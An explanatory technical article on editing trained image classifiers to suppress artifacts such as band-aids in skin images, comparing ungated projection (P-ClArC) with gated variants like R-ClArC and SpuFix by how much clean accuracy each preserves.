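# Whether suppressing an artifact only in flagged inputs reduces accuracy loss on clean data

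## Artifacts, artifact directions and why suppression harms clean inputs

In image classification, an artifact is an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but should not influence the prediction. Examples include a ruler beside a skin lesion and a scanner's watermark on an X-ray. Neural networks trained on such images often rely on the artifact. Retraining them takes time and requires the training data, so researchers also edit trained networks: they find the direction in the network's internal activations that represents the artifact and suppress it for every input. The edit takes little computation, but it can lower accuracy on clean inputs, which are images without the artifact. The clean loss is this drop in percentage points. A gate can limit the loss by applying the edit only to some inputs. How much it helps depends on what causes the loss.

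### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions, such as real-world use. A standard example is the band-aids in images of skin lesions published with diagnoses by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a popular ISIC dataset, about half of the benign images contain a colourful patch and none of the malignant ones do. A network trained on these images learned to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. That rule is never wrong within the dataset, but a patient in a clinic may well have a band-aid next to a melanoma, and classifying the melanoma as benign could be fatal.

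The shortcut also distorts measured accuracy. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares an ordinary network with one fine-tuned to ignore patches, using a version of the data in which 9,209 of 21,654 images have them. It reports that the ordinary network was more accurate than the fine-tuned one with patches present but less accurate with them removed, when its classification of benign lesions was no better than chance.

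Some of the high accuracy on patch images probably doesn't come from the shortcut. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) points out that these images are consistently at a lower scale and may be easier to classify. When Rieger and colleagues trained a network without any patch images, its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one) was still higher on the full test set, at 0.93, than on patch-free test images, at 0.88, which fits this explanation.

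### The artifact as a direction

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, its activations. In a layer with m neurons, an image's activations are a point *a* in m-dimensional space. The rest of the network, called the head, turns that point into class scores. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space rather than to a single neuron. A concept activation vector (CAV) points from the activations of images without a concept towards those of images with it. When the concept is an artifact, the CAV is an estimate of the artifact direction, *v*.

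There are two common ways to estimate it. The older one is to train a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM), to separate images with the artifact from images without it, and to take the classifier's weight vector as *v*. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose the pattern CAV instead:

v ∝ cov(a, t) / var(t)

Here *t* is the artifact label, 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if not. With binary labels, the formula reduces to the mean activation of images with the artifact minus the mean activation of images without it.

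The two estimates can point in quite different directions because the classifier is trained only to separate the two groups. For example, in a layer with two neurons, an artifact might raise the first activation by 1 and leave the second unchanged, while both neurons share some noise, say from the brightness of the image. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels part of that noise and makes the groups easier to separate. The second neuron therefore gets a negative weight, although the artifact doesn't affect it. Pahde and colleagues derive the size of this error. If the shared noise has variance 1 along the diagonal and each neuron has independent noise of variance 0.1, the weight vector is proportional to (1, −0.83), about 40 degrees away from the true direction. The difference of means stays at (1, 0) on average, since noise unrelated to the artifact averages out. However,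 features that tend to accompany the artifact will also contaminate the pattern CAV.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested both estimators by inserting an artifact into images and computing the cosine similarity between each CAV and the resulting change in activations (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). For a green box added to pictures of birds, in ResNet18, the pattern CAV scored 0.82 and the SVM weights 0.10 when the CAVs came from pairs of images that differed only in the box. The scores were 0.56 and 0.04 when the CAVs came from ordinary dataset images, which are often all a practitioner has.

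In another network, EfficientNet-B0, with CAVs computed from ordinary ISIC images, the SVM weights were closer to the true change than the pattern CAV was for all three artifacts tested. For band-aids and skin markers, though, neither estimate was much better than a random direction, with every score between −0.08 and 0.08.

Pahde and colleagues found that the SVM weights were better for determining whether an artifact is present. A system can therefore sensibly use a pattern CAV to suppress the artifact and a classifier to detect it, as Bareeva and colleagues do.

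### Projecting the artifact out

The standard method of suppression is Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC). It comes from Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. P-ClArC replaces each activation *a* with

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

where *v* has unit length and *z* is the mean activation of clean inputs. The product vᵀ(a − z) is a single number: how far the input lies from the clean mean, measured along *v*. The formula subtracts exactly that much of *v*. Afterwards every input has the same position along *v*, namely that of *z*, so the head can no longer use the direction to tell one input from another. Everything at right angles to *v* stays as it was. For several artifacts at once, the method removes the whole subspace that their directions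 span.

A made-up example with two neurons shows both the benefit and the harm. Let *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *z* = (1, 2), and let the head add the two activations and predict class 1 if the sum exceeds 5. A class-0 image with the artifact has activation (8, 3). Its offset from *z* is (7, 1), whose component along *v* is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Subtracting 5*v* = (3, 4) from the activation leaves (5, −1).

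| Input | a | vᵀ(a − z) | h(a) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, with artifact | (8, 3) | 5 | (5, −1) | 11 (class 1, wrong) | 4 (class 0, right) |
| Same image, no artifact | (5, −1) | 0 | (5, −1) | 4 (class 0, right) | 4 (class 0, right) |
| Class 1, no artifact | (3, 3) | 2 | (1.8, 1.4) | 6 (class 1, right) | 3.2 (class 0, wrong) |

In the first two rows, P-ClArC correctly maps the image with the artifact onto the activation it would have had without the artifact, and leaves the clean version unchanged. The third input is also clean, but its activation happens to lie 2 units along *v*. P-ClArC removes those 2 units as if they came from the artifact, which flips the prediction.

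The method assumes, first, that adding the artifact to an image raises its activation along *v*. If this fails, for instance because the estimate of *v* is poor, suppression leaves some of the artifact's influence in place. The method also assumes that the network encodes all other concepts at right angles to *v*, so that clean inputs do not vary along it. Anders and colleagues call this "a strong assumption". If it holds, vᵀ(a − z) is close to zero for every clean input, so h(a) is close to *a* and suppression causes almost no accuracy loss on clean data.

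For a head that computes a weighted sum wᵀa, as in the example, the damage has a simple form. Suppression changes the score by

−(wᵀv) · vᵀ(a − z)

The first factor measures how much the head's output depends on the artifact direction. It is usually large, since a network that didn't use the direction would need no correction. The harm therefore depends mainly on the second factor, the clean input's own position along *v*. The predicted label changes only if the shift moves the input across the decision boundary, so inputs with a small margin are most at risk. Real heads often have several layers, which makes the formula only an approximation, but the same two quantities matter.

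### Overlap between artifact and class

Clean inputs vary along *v* in practice, and in the worst cases this variation correlates with the class. Bareeva and colleagues built such a case with FunnyBirds, a framework that renders artificial birds from interchangeable parts. They generated two classes of bird, placed a green box in a third of the class-0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1. This creates a backdoor, meaning that the trained network should predict class 1 for any image with the box. They then plotted the positions of 500 clean images along the box's direction in ResNet18. The class-1 birds scored markedly high, although their images contained no box. Suppressing the direction pushed these birds towards class 0, and across the decision boundary often enough to bring accuracy on clean images below 50 percent.

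The overlap is not very surprising. Training required the same output for a green box and for the body parts of a class-1 bird, and the correction acts after the last convolutional layer, close to that output. The choice of *z* probably increases the harm to clean inputs. Bareeva and colleagues computed the CAV from class-0 birds with and without the box. If *z* is the mean of those box-free images, as their definition implies, P-ClArC moves every bird to the position of a typical class-0 bird along *v*. This has little effect on class-0 birds but removes part of what marked class-1 birds as class 1.

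A backdoor is an extreme case, however. Anders and colleagues note that a backdoor has to override the valid features in an image, whereas a natural artifact nearly always appears alongside valid evidence for the class and so has a weaker influence. Natural artifacts still overlap with useful features. In the ISIC images, Bareeva and colleagues studied "reflection", a bright spot from the light source. Clean images with pale skin or white skin patches also scored high along the reflection direction, and those traits may matter for the diagnosis.

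The overlap between artifact directions and class directions varies widely. In a ten-class version of FunnyBirds, Bareeva and colleagues put ten background objects into images of class 0 only, and compared each object's direction in EfficientNet-B0 with the mean direction of each class. One object's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with class 2 and −0.80 with class 4, though the object had never appeared with either class. Another's similarity was at most 0.33 in absolute value for every class.

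Cosines alone do not prove that overlap causes the clean loss, but changing the direction while keeping the network fixed gives better evidence. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They added a timestamp to 40 percent of the blond-haired faces in a photo collection and to 0.5 percent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The pattern CAV for the timestamp then also captured the box. P-ClArC with this CAV helped only slightly on images with timestamps and sharply reduced accuracy on clean ones. With a CAV adjusted to be at right angles to the other known concepts, the same network did well on both.

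Overlap therefore seems to be the main cause, but the experiment does not show whether it comes from the network or from the estimate of *v*. The network may encode two concepts along a shared direction, or the estimate may include part of a neighbouring concept that the network represents separately. The adjusted CAV also located the timestamp more precisely in the image, which suggests that the estimate caused at least part of the problem. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) finds a similar pattern in image generators, where erasing a concept disturbs neighbouring concepts more when its activations overlap more with theirs.

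### Test sets and detector measures

Experiments in this field use a clean test set, which contains no artifacts, and a biased test set, which has the artifact inserted into inputs of every class and often into every image. Some papers call the biased set "poisoned" or "attacked". The gap in accuracy between the two sets shows how much a network depends on the artifact. For example, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) added a black, microscope-like circle to 20 percent of the melanoma images in an ISIC dataset. A ResNet50 trained on this data had an accuracy of 0.87 on clean images and 0.28 when every test image had the circle. Accuracy loss on clean data has to be measured on artifact-free images, because accuracy on images with the artifact includes gains from the shortcut, which suppression is supposed to remove.

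A gate that looks for the artifact needs a detector, a classifier that flags the inputs in which the artifact seems to be present. Three numbers describe the situation it works in:

- Sensitivity is the share of inputs with the artifact that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags.
- Prevalence is the share of all inputs that contain the artifact.

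Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and processes 1,000 images. At a prevalence of 4 percent, it flags 36 of the 40 images with the artifact and 48 of the 960 clean ones, so most of the suppressed images are clean. At 43 percent, roughly the prevalence of patches in the ISIC data above, it flags 387 images with the artifact and about 29 clean ones. Only the false-positive rate matters in a clean test set, where prevalence is zero, and only sensitivity matters in a fully biased one, where it is 100 percent, so neither test set reveals this difference.

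## How a gate decides which inputs to correct

Bareeva and colleagues proposed Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC) to limit the harm that P-ClArC does to clean inputs. It uses the same projection, but first selects which artifacts, if any, to remove from each input.

### The steps of R-ClArC

The method needs a list of known artifacts, a direction for each, and a condition function r. For an input x, r(x) returns the set of artifacts to remove. R-ClArC then works as follows:

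1. Run the network on the input and keep the activation *a* of the layer in which suppression takes place.
2. Compute r(x).
3. If r(x) is empty, output the network's ordinary prediction.
4. Otherwise, project the directions of the artifacts in r(x), and no others, out of *a*, and run the head again on the result.

If the condition selects no artifacts to suppress for an input, R-ClArC leaves the original network's prediction unchanged. All of its accuracy loss on clean data therefore comes from clean inputs that meet the condition.

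For step 4, let *V* be the matrix whose columns are the selected directions, and *z* the mean activation of images that contain none of the selected artifacts. The corrected activation is

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

Bareeva and colleagues derive this formula as the smallest change to *a* that gives it the same position as *z* along every selected direction. With a single direction of unit length, VᵀV is 1 and this reduces to the P-ClArC formula.

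The inverse matters when directions overlap. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation's offset from *z* is (2, 1, 5). The offset has a component of 2 along each direction. Subtracting both leaves (−1.2, −0.6, 5), which overshoots because it removes the directions' shared part twice. With the inverse, the formula leaves (0, 0, 5).

Suppressing each additional artifact removes one more dimension from the activation. The gate can therefore reduce the harm even for inputs that it corrects. For example, if a skin image contains a band-aid, the gate removes only the band-aid direction, whereas P-ClArC would also remove the directions of every other known artifact.

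### Five possible conditions

Bareeva and colleagues list five conditions that could trigger a correction:

| Condition | The gate removes an artifact if | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | the network predicts a class associated with the artifact | a list of classes for each artifact |
| Artifact presence | a detector finds the artifact in the input | a trained detector |
| Artifact relevance | the artifact contributed to the prediction | a method that attributes predictions to features |
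| Prediction strategy | the network handles the input in a way that people have judged undesirable | clusters of similar predictions, with human judgements |
| Expert decision | an expert asks for it after inspecting the prediction | an expert's time |

They tested predicted class, artifact presence and the combination of the two. They leave relevance and strategy to future work.

The class condition suits features that are artifacts for one class and valid evidence for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdles look striped, so suppressing them may also suppress stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras. Under the class condition, the gate corrects images that the network classifies as horses but not those it classifies as zebras.

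In the ISIC experiments, the class condition linked band-aids and skin markers to common moles, and skin markers and reflections to benign keratosis. The correction therefore removes the band-aid and skin-marker directions from any image the network classifies as a common mole, whether or not it contains either object, and removes nothing from images classified as melanoma.

The class condition does not protect clean images of the associated class, which may need protection most. In the green-box experiment, the associated class is class 1. Suppression lowers accuracy on class-1 birds and hardly affects it on class-0 birds, but the condition exempts only the class-0 birds from suppression.

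The presence condition can leave clean inputs of any class uncorrected, but only as reliably as its detector works. It also corrects images in which the artifact is present but did not affect the prediction. A relevance condition would leave those images uncorrected. It would use an attribution method such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a class score back through the network and assigns each neuron a share of it. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues point out that these shares are class-specific, so they can distinguish classes for which a concept is an artifact from those for which it is valid.

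The strategy condition would group predictions by their attributions. One method fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the relevance scores of many inputs and treats the centre of each cluster as a typical strategy. A person then decides which clusters are undesirable, and the gate corrects new inputs that fall into them. Pahde and colleagues used such clusters to discover artifacts in medical datasets, but not to control a gate. In one cluster, for example, all the images contained band-aids.

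### The detector and its labels

For each artifact, Bareeva and colleagues trained a linear SVM on the activations of the last convolutional layer, the same layer where they suppress the artifact. The SVM flags an input if wᵀa + b is positive, where *w* and *b* are its learned weights and offset. Sharing the layer saves computation because the detector uses activations that the network has to compute anyway. A gate based only on the artifact's presence can therefore act before the head runs. A gate that uses the class condition has to run the head once to get a prediction, and again for the inputs it corrects.

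The detector and the suppression use different directions in the same layer. The previous section's example of two neurons with shared noise shows why this helps. In that example, the artifact adds (1, 0) to the activation, and the SVM weights are proportional to (1, −0.83). If a clean image is unusually bright and this raises both activations by 2, the image moves 2 units along the artifact direction, twice as far as the artifact would move it. The detector's score rises by only 2 − 1.66 = 0.34, compared with 1 for the artifact. An SVM could therefore avoid flagging this image, while a threshold on the artifact direction would flag it.

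The detector needs a yes-or-no label for each training image and each artifact. Estimating the artifact direction from ordinary images requires the same labels, so the gate adds no new kind of annotation. But Bareeva and colleagues used separate data for the two tasks. For the ISIC directions, they pasted each artifact onto 1,000 clean images from the associated classes and compared the two versions. For the detectors, they used all the dataset images known to contain the artifact and a sample of the others, capping the ratio between the groups at 5. They weighted the groups to compensate for their unequal sizes. On the 20 percent of images they held out, the detectors' accuracy ranged from 88.6 to 100 percent.

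Pahde and colleagues describe a faster way to label thousands of images than checking each by hand. They fit a CAV to a few known examples, rank the remaining images by their position along it, and have a person check only the highest-ranked ones. The corrected labels then give a better CAV, and the cycle repeats. In their rankings, the highest-scoring images not labelled as containing a ruler or pacemaker actually contained one. If such images enter a detector's training set as clean examples, they will probably lower its sensitivity.

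The best layer for detection also depends on the artifact. Pahde and colleagues could detect pacemakers in chest X-rays from layers near the output but not from early ones. Using the suppression layer for detection is convenient but may not be the most accurate option.

### A toy example in three dimensions

To illustrate the conditions, Bareeva and colleagues generated four groups of 500 points in three-dimensional space, trained a small network to separate two classes, and applied the corrections directly to the points. The last column below gives the calculated mean of each group after P-ClArC removes both artifacts, assuming the clean class-1 points are the reference for both.

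| Group | Class | Mean | Mean after P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | (0, 8, 0) | (0, 8, 0) |
| Artifact 1 | 1 | (1, 8, 8) | (0, 8, 0) |
| Artifact 2 | 1 | (1, 1, 8) | (0, 8, 0) |
| Clean | 2 | (6, 1, 1) | (5.8, 8, −0.7) |

P-ClArC maps both artifact groups onto the clean class-1 points, as it should. But the two artifacts differ only in the second coordinate, so removing both directions sets that coordinate to 8 for every point. Class-2 points normally have a value near 1, so the correction moves them to a region that had no class-2 training points, and many cross the decision boundary.

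Both conditions avoid this. The class condition doesn't move points that the network assigns to class 2, and the presence condition moves only points that an SVM flags. Accuracy stayed high in both cases. Artifacts are easy to detect in this example, though, because the third coordinate is about 8 for points with an artifact and 0 or 1 for the others. All the artifact points also belong to class 1, the class that the artifacts indicate, so a gate that never corrected anything would have kept accuracy just as high.

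### Graded gates

R-ClArC has a hard gate: it applies each correction fully or not at all. A graded gate instead scales the correction by a number g between 0 and 1:

h(a) = a − g(x) · v vᵀ(a − z)

*SCOPE* (Cai, Kim et al., 2026) uses a gate of this form to make a classifier forget whole classes, computing g from the network's own class scores. The paper proves that the damage to the remaining classes, measured as the squared change in their scores, is at most a constant times √α. Here α is the average of g over inputs that the gate should leave alone, which for a hard gate is the false-positive rate.

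Two gates with the same bound can do different amounts of damage. A hard gate that flags a random 5 percent of clean inputs causes 5 percent of the squared change that ungated suppression would cause. A graded gate with g = 0.05 on every clean input causes 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of that change.

However, a graded gate may correct too weakly. In the previous section's worked example, the network predicts class 1 when the score is above 5. The class-0 image with the artifact has a score of 11, which full suppression lowers by 7, so its prediction becomes right only if g is at least 0.86. The clean class-1 image has a score of 6, which full suppression lowers by 2.8, so its prediction stays right as long as g is below 0.36. A graded gate works for both images if it meets both conditions.

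### SpuFix and other gates without a detector

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, developed SpuFix for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the last layer, the score of a class is a sum of contributions from individual neurons. SpuFix applies principal component analysis to these contributions over the training images of the class, which splits the score into components:

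f(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

αₗ(x) is the amount that component l adds to a class's score, relative to the average training image of that class. One component of the hummingbird score, for example, responds to bird feeders. For each component that people have marked as spurious, SpuFix replaces αₗ(x) with min(αₗ(x), 0). If a feeder adds 3 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix subtracts the 3, but if the component lowers the score by 1, SpuFix keeps that reduction.

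SpuFix thus uses the sign of α in place of a detector. The amount it subtracts shrinks to zero as α does, so the correction doesn't jump at the threshold, whereas in R-ClArC a tiny change in the detector's score can switch on the whole correction. SpuFix also changes only the score of the affected class, so for an image of a bee on a bird feeder, it lowers the hummingbird score and leaves the bee score unchanged.

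People still have to label components, but not images. Neuhaus and colleagues showed a labeller ten components for each class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained. SpuFix can transfer these to another network by finding the direction whose activity varies most closely with α. The calculation is the same as for a pattern CAV, with α in place of the yes-or-no artifact label.

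Neuhaus and colleagues found the components using a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. SpuFix lowered this network's ImageNet accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. They measured reliance on spurious features by how well the network's class probability separated images of a class from images that showed only its spurious feature. With SpuFix, the average AUC for this separation rose from 0.630 to 0.763. They argue that some of the additional errors are harmless, because the object was often not visible in the cropped test image and the network had predicted the class from context.

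In more accurate networks, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, but the benefit was also smaller. For example, ConvNeXt-L's AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819. None of these figures strictly measures accuracy loss on clean data, because ImageNet's test images also contain spurious features. They also compare SpuFix with the uncorrected network rather than with a network whose components are completely removed, so they don't measure how much accuracy the min(α, 0) rule preserves.

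Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use a related rule without calling it a gate. They split each activation into non-negative amounts of learned concepts and subtract the concepts that seem spurious. If an image contains none of these spurious concepts, its activation stays the same. When the task was to recognise blond hair, overall accuracy fell from 95.3 to 94.9 percent, while accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 43.4 to 53.8 percent.

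*GRACE* (2026) applies a smooth gate to image generators. The gate measures the fraction of an activation's length that lies within the unwanted concept's subspace, and its value g rises from near 0 to near 1 as that fraction passes a threshold. The threshold is slightly above √(K/C), the fraction expected by chance when the subspace has K dimensions and the layer has C channels.

All three methods base the gate on the same quantity they remove. They therefore need no separate detector, but a clean input with a high value for a valid reason looks just like an input with the artifact. The methods would strongly correct the bright image from the SVM example.

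### Scaling by probability

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose a gate for language models that uses the distribution of each neuron's activations. Let p(x | c) be the density of activation x on inputs with the target concept c. The probability that x came from the target concept, if all k concepts are equally common, is

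π(x) = p(x | c) / Σₘ p(x | cₘ)

The method multiplies a neuron's activation x by 1 − π(x) if x lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the target concept's mean, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Within this range, an activation that is three times as likely under the target concept as under the only alternative has π = 0.75 and is reduced to a quarter of its value. The method uses histograms of each neuron's activations instead of a detector. Building them requires training inputs with a label for every concept, not just the target.

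If an artifact is rare, assuming that concepts are equally common would make the method suppress clean inputs far too strongly. At a prevalence of 4 percent, the probability in the same example would be 0.11 instead of 0.75. Even a neuron that carries no information about the artifact would lose half its activation on typical inputs, since π would be 0.5.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared several ways of suppressing a concept. The results below are for news topics in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target topic minus the average drop on other topics, and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text.

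| Method | Treatment of activations | Selectivity | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | set to zero for every input | 0.096 | 16.91 |
| Range masking | set to zero if within the concept's typical range | 0.081 | 1.03 |
| Adaptive dampening | scaled by distance from the concept's mean | 0.050 | 0.55 |
| Posterior attenuation | scaled by 1 − π(x) | 0.347 | 0.39 |

Adding a hard gate removed most of the side effects of full masking but made the suppression slightly less selective. Range masking and adaptive dampening offer the closest comparison of hard and graded gates, since both act on strongly activated neurons and use only the target concept's distribution. Grading roughly halved the increase in perplexity but also reduced selectivity. Posterior attenuation did better on both measures, probably because it also takes the other concepts into account. On a dataset of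 encyclopedia categories, however, it was less selective than range masking (0.113 compared with 0.168), although it still increased perplexity much less (0.08 compared with 0.70).

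## The case for gating: clean accuracy with and without a gate

Bareeva and colleagues present gating as a way to keep the advantages of suppression over retraining without applying suppression to clean inputs. They argue that, besides the computation retraining requires, cleaning the training data takes a lot of manual work and can introduce new biases, and that partial retraining can strengthen unlabelled shortcuts.

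A better estimate of the artifact direction might also reduce the harm to clean inputs. But Bareeva and colleagues argue that gating can help however precise the direction is, because some features are artifacts for one class and valid evidence for another, as with the hurdles and zebras. They also think gating could work with other suppression methods, though they tested it only with P-ClArC. In an image with the artifact, the projection can still remove valid features, and they don't claim that gating prevents this.

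Two studies have measured how much clean accuracy a gate preserves. Their results are easier to compare as the share of the clean loss that the gate avoids:

share avoided = (gated accuracy − P-ClArC accuracy) / (original accuracy − P-ClArC accuracy)

If suppressing the artifact in every image lowers clean accuracy from 80 to 60 percent and gated suppression lowers it only to 78, the gate avoids 18 of the 20 points of loss, or 90 percent. A gate that never corrected any image would avoid all of the loss, so a high percentage is useful only if the gate still corrects images with the artifact.

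### Natural artifacts in skin images

The more realistic test in Bareeva and colleagues uses ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 skin images in eight classes, with three naturally occurring artifacts: band-aids, skin markers and reflections. They trained three networks and compared P-ClArC without a gate to versions with three different gates. The class gate uses the class condition described above, the artifact gate uses the presence condition, and the combined gate removes an artifact only if both conditions hold. The table gives accuracy on clean images in percent.

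| Network | No suppression | P-ClArC | Class gate | Artifact gate | Combined gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

Without a gate, P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by between 15.7 and 33.8 points. In the order of the table, the artifact gate prevented 99, 98 and 95 percent of this loss, the combined gate 99, 98 and 97 percent, and the class gate 100, 92 and 80 percent.

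Accuracy understates how badly P-ClArC damaged EfficientNet-B0. Bareeva and colleagues also report that the network's F1 score with P-ClArC was only 8.5 percent. For a single class, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the class's images that the network finds and the share of its predictions of that class that are right. The overall score appears to be the average over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A network that gave every image the same label would score 8.5 percent if the label were right 51.5 percent of the time, because its F1 would be 68 percent for that class and 0 for the other seven. With P-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0 was almost certainly giving every image the same label, so its remaining accuracy only reflects how common that class is.

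The single answer was probably "common mole", the largest class in ISIC2019. This would also explain why the class gate did worst in this network. This gate corrects every image the network classifies as a common mole or benign keratosis. If suppression pushes images towards "common mole", keratoses would be mislabelled as moles, while moles would keep their correct label. The class gate lowered F1 from 82.0 to 71.6 percent, about as much as failing completely on one of the eight classes would, which fits this explanation.

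### Artificial birds with one artifact or ten

The FunnyBirds experiments give more control over the artifacts. One version is the green-box backdoor described earlier. The other is the ten-class version, in which half of the class-0 training images contain between one and ten of the background objects. Bareeva and colleagues made the shortcut attractive by letting classes 0 to 3 differ only in the beak. They also gave all images a similar number of background objects, so that the network couldn't use clutter as a cue. Clean accuracy was as follows, again in percent:

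| Version | Network | No suppression | P-ClArC | Class gate | Artifact gate | Combined gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Backdoor | VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| Backdoor | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Ten artifacts | ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Ten artifacts | VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
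| Ten artifacts | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |

Removing ten directions from every image reduced the networks' accuracy to that of random guessing or lower. The artifact gate avoided 99, 95 and 95 percent of this loss, and 98, 91 and 100 percent in the backdoor version.

The class gate did well in five of the six rows but avoided none of the loss in the backdoored ResNet18. The test set is small enough to see why by converting the percentages into numbers of birds. The set has 100 birds per class, and all the reported figures fit 33 class-0 birds having a green box, which leaves 67 clean birds from class 0 and 100 from class 1. P-ClArC's accuracy of 40.1 percent is 67 out of these 167. Together with its F1 of 28.6 percent, this means the corrected network assigned every clean bird to class 0.

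The class gate exempts only class-0 birds, which suppression doesn't harm here. It still applies suppression to the clean class-1 birds, so the network assigns every bird to class 0, as it does without a gate. The artifact gate exempts most class-1 birds, and with it the network classifies 163 of the 167 clean birds correctly, compared with 165 for the original network.

In VGG16, suppression shifted predictions in the opposite direction, toward class 1. P-ClArC's accuracy of 59.9 percent is 100 out of 167, so the network assigned every clean bird to class 1. The class gate corrects only birds that the network already assigns to class 1, so it changes no predictions. It therefore loses no clean accuracy, but it also leaves the backdoor intact. The artifact gate reduces the number of correct predictions by six, because any clean class-0 bird that its detector flags moves to class 1.

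The loss with a class gate therefore depends on whether suppression moves images out of the linked class, and on how many clean images that class has. With ten artifacts, the linked class is class 0. The figures fit a test set of 934 clean birds, only 34 of them in class 0, so the class gate could hardly lose more than 4 points whatever the suppression did. In EfficientNet-B0 it lost 3.2 points, or 30 birds. P-ClArC seems to have made this network assign every bird to a single class other than class 0, so the class gate probably lost nearly all the clean class-0 birds that the network had recognised. The loss would have been much larger if the test set had contained more of these birds.

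The combined gate corrects an artifact only when both single gates would, so it should change the fewest clean predictions. Across the six rows and the three ISIC networks, its clean accuracy was never below the artifact gate's and fell below the class gate's only once, by 0.3 points. Bareeva and colleagues report one figure per network without error bars, so a difference that small means little.

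### How destructive the ungated version was

Accuracy and F1 together indicate that P-ClArC reduced the network to a single label for clean images in five of the nine cases:

- ResNet18 and VGG16 with the backdoor
- ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 with ten artifacts
- EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC2019

Nobody would deploy such a network, so avoiding 95 percent of its clean loss is less impressive than it sounds. The realistic alternatives are to leave the network uncorrected or to use a milder correction. The loss that remains with the gate is more useful for deciding whether to correct a network at all. It ranged from 0 to 4.2 points for the artifact gate and from 0 to 3.2 points for the combined gate.

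A collapse to one label also affects the images the gate corrects. In the backdoored ResNet18, every flagged bird is labeled class 0, whatever it looks like. This is correct for the birds with boxes in the test set only because they all belong to class 0.

### Inserted artifacts in medical data

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues tested the gated method, which they call rP-ClArC, with artifacts that they inserted into medical data. Each artifact went into training examples of a single class:

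- In ISIC2019, the artifact was the microscope-like circle described earlier, in melanoma images.
- In HyperKvasir, a set of 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract, they added a timestamp to 10 percent of the images showing disease.
- In CheXpert, from which they used 28,878 chest X-rays, they brightened 10 percent of the images showing an enlarged heart.

Pahde and colleagues held out a tenth of each dataset for testing. A clean image here is one without the inserted artifact, though it may still contain a natural one, such as a ruler. They describe the gate only briefly, saying that it corrects inputs that meet a condition, such as containing the artifact according to the CAV. The table gives clean accuracy as a fraction.

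| Dataset | Network | No suppression | P-ClArC | Gated version | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 98% |
| HyperKvasir | VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 100% |
| CheXpert | VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 100% |
| ISIC2019 | ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 100% |
| HyperKvasir | ResNet50 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 100% |
| CheXpert | ResNet50 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 100% |

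The shares are approximate because the accuracies are given to only two decimal places, so two networks listed at 0.87 can differ by almost a point. For ResNet50 on ISIC2019, where P-ClArC lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, the true share could be as low as 80 percent. Still, the gated version stayed within about 2 points of the original network in every row, including those where P-ClArC lost 14, 19 and 43 points.

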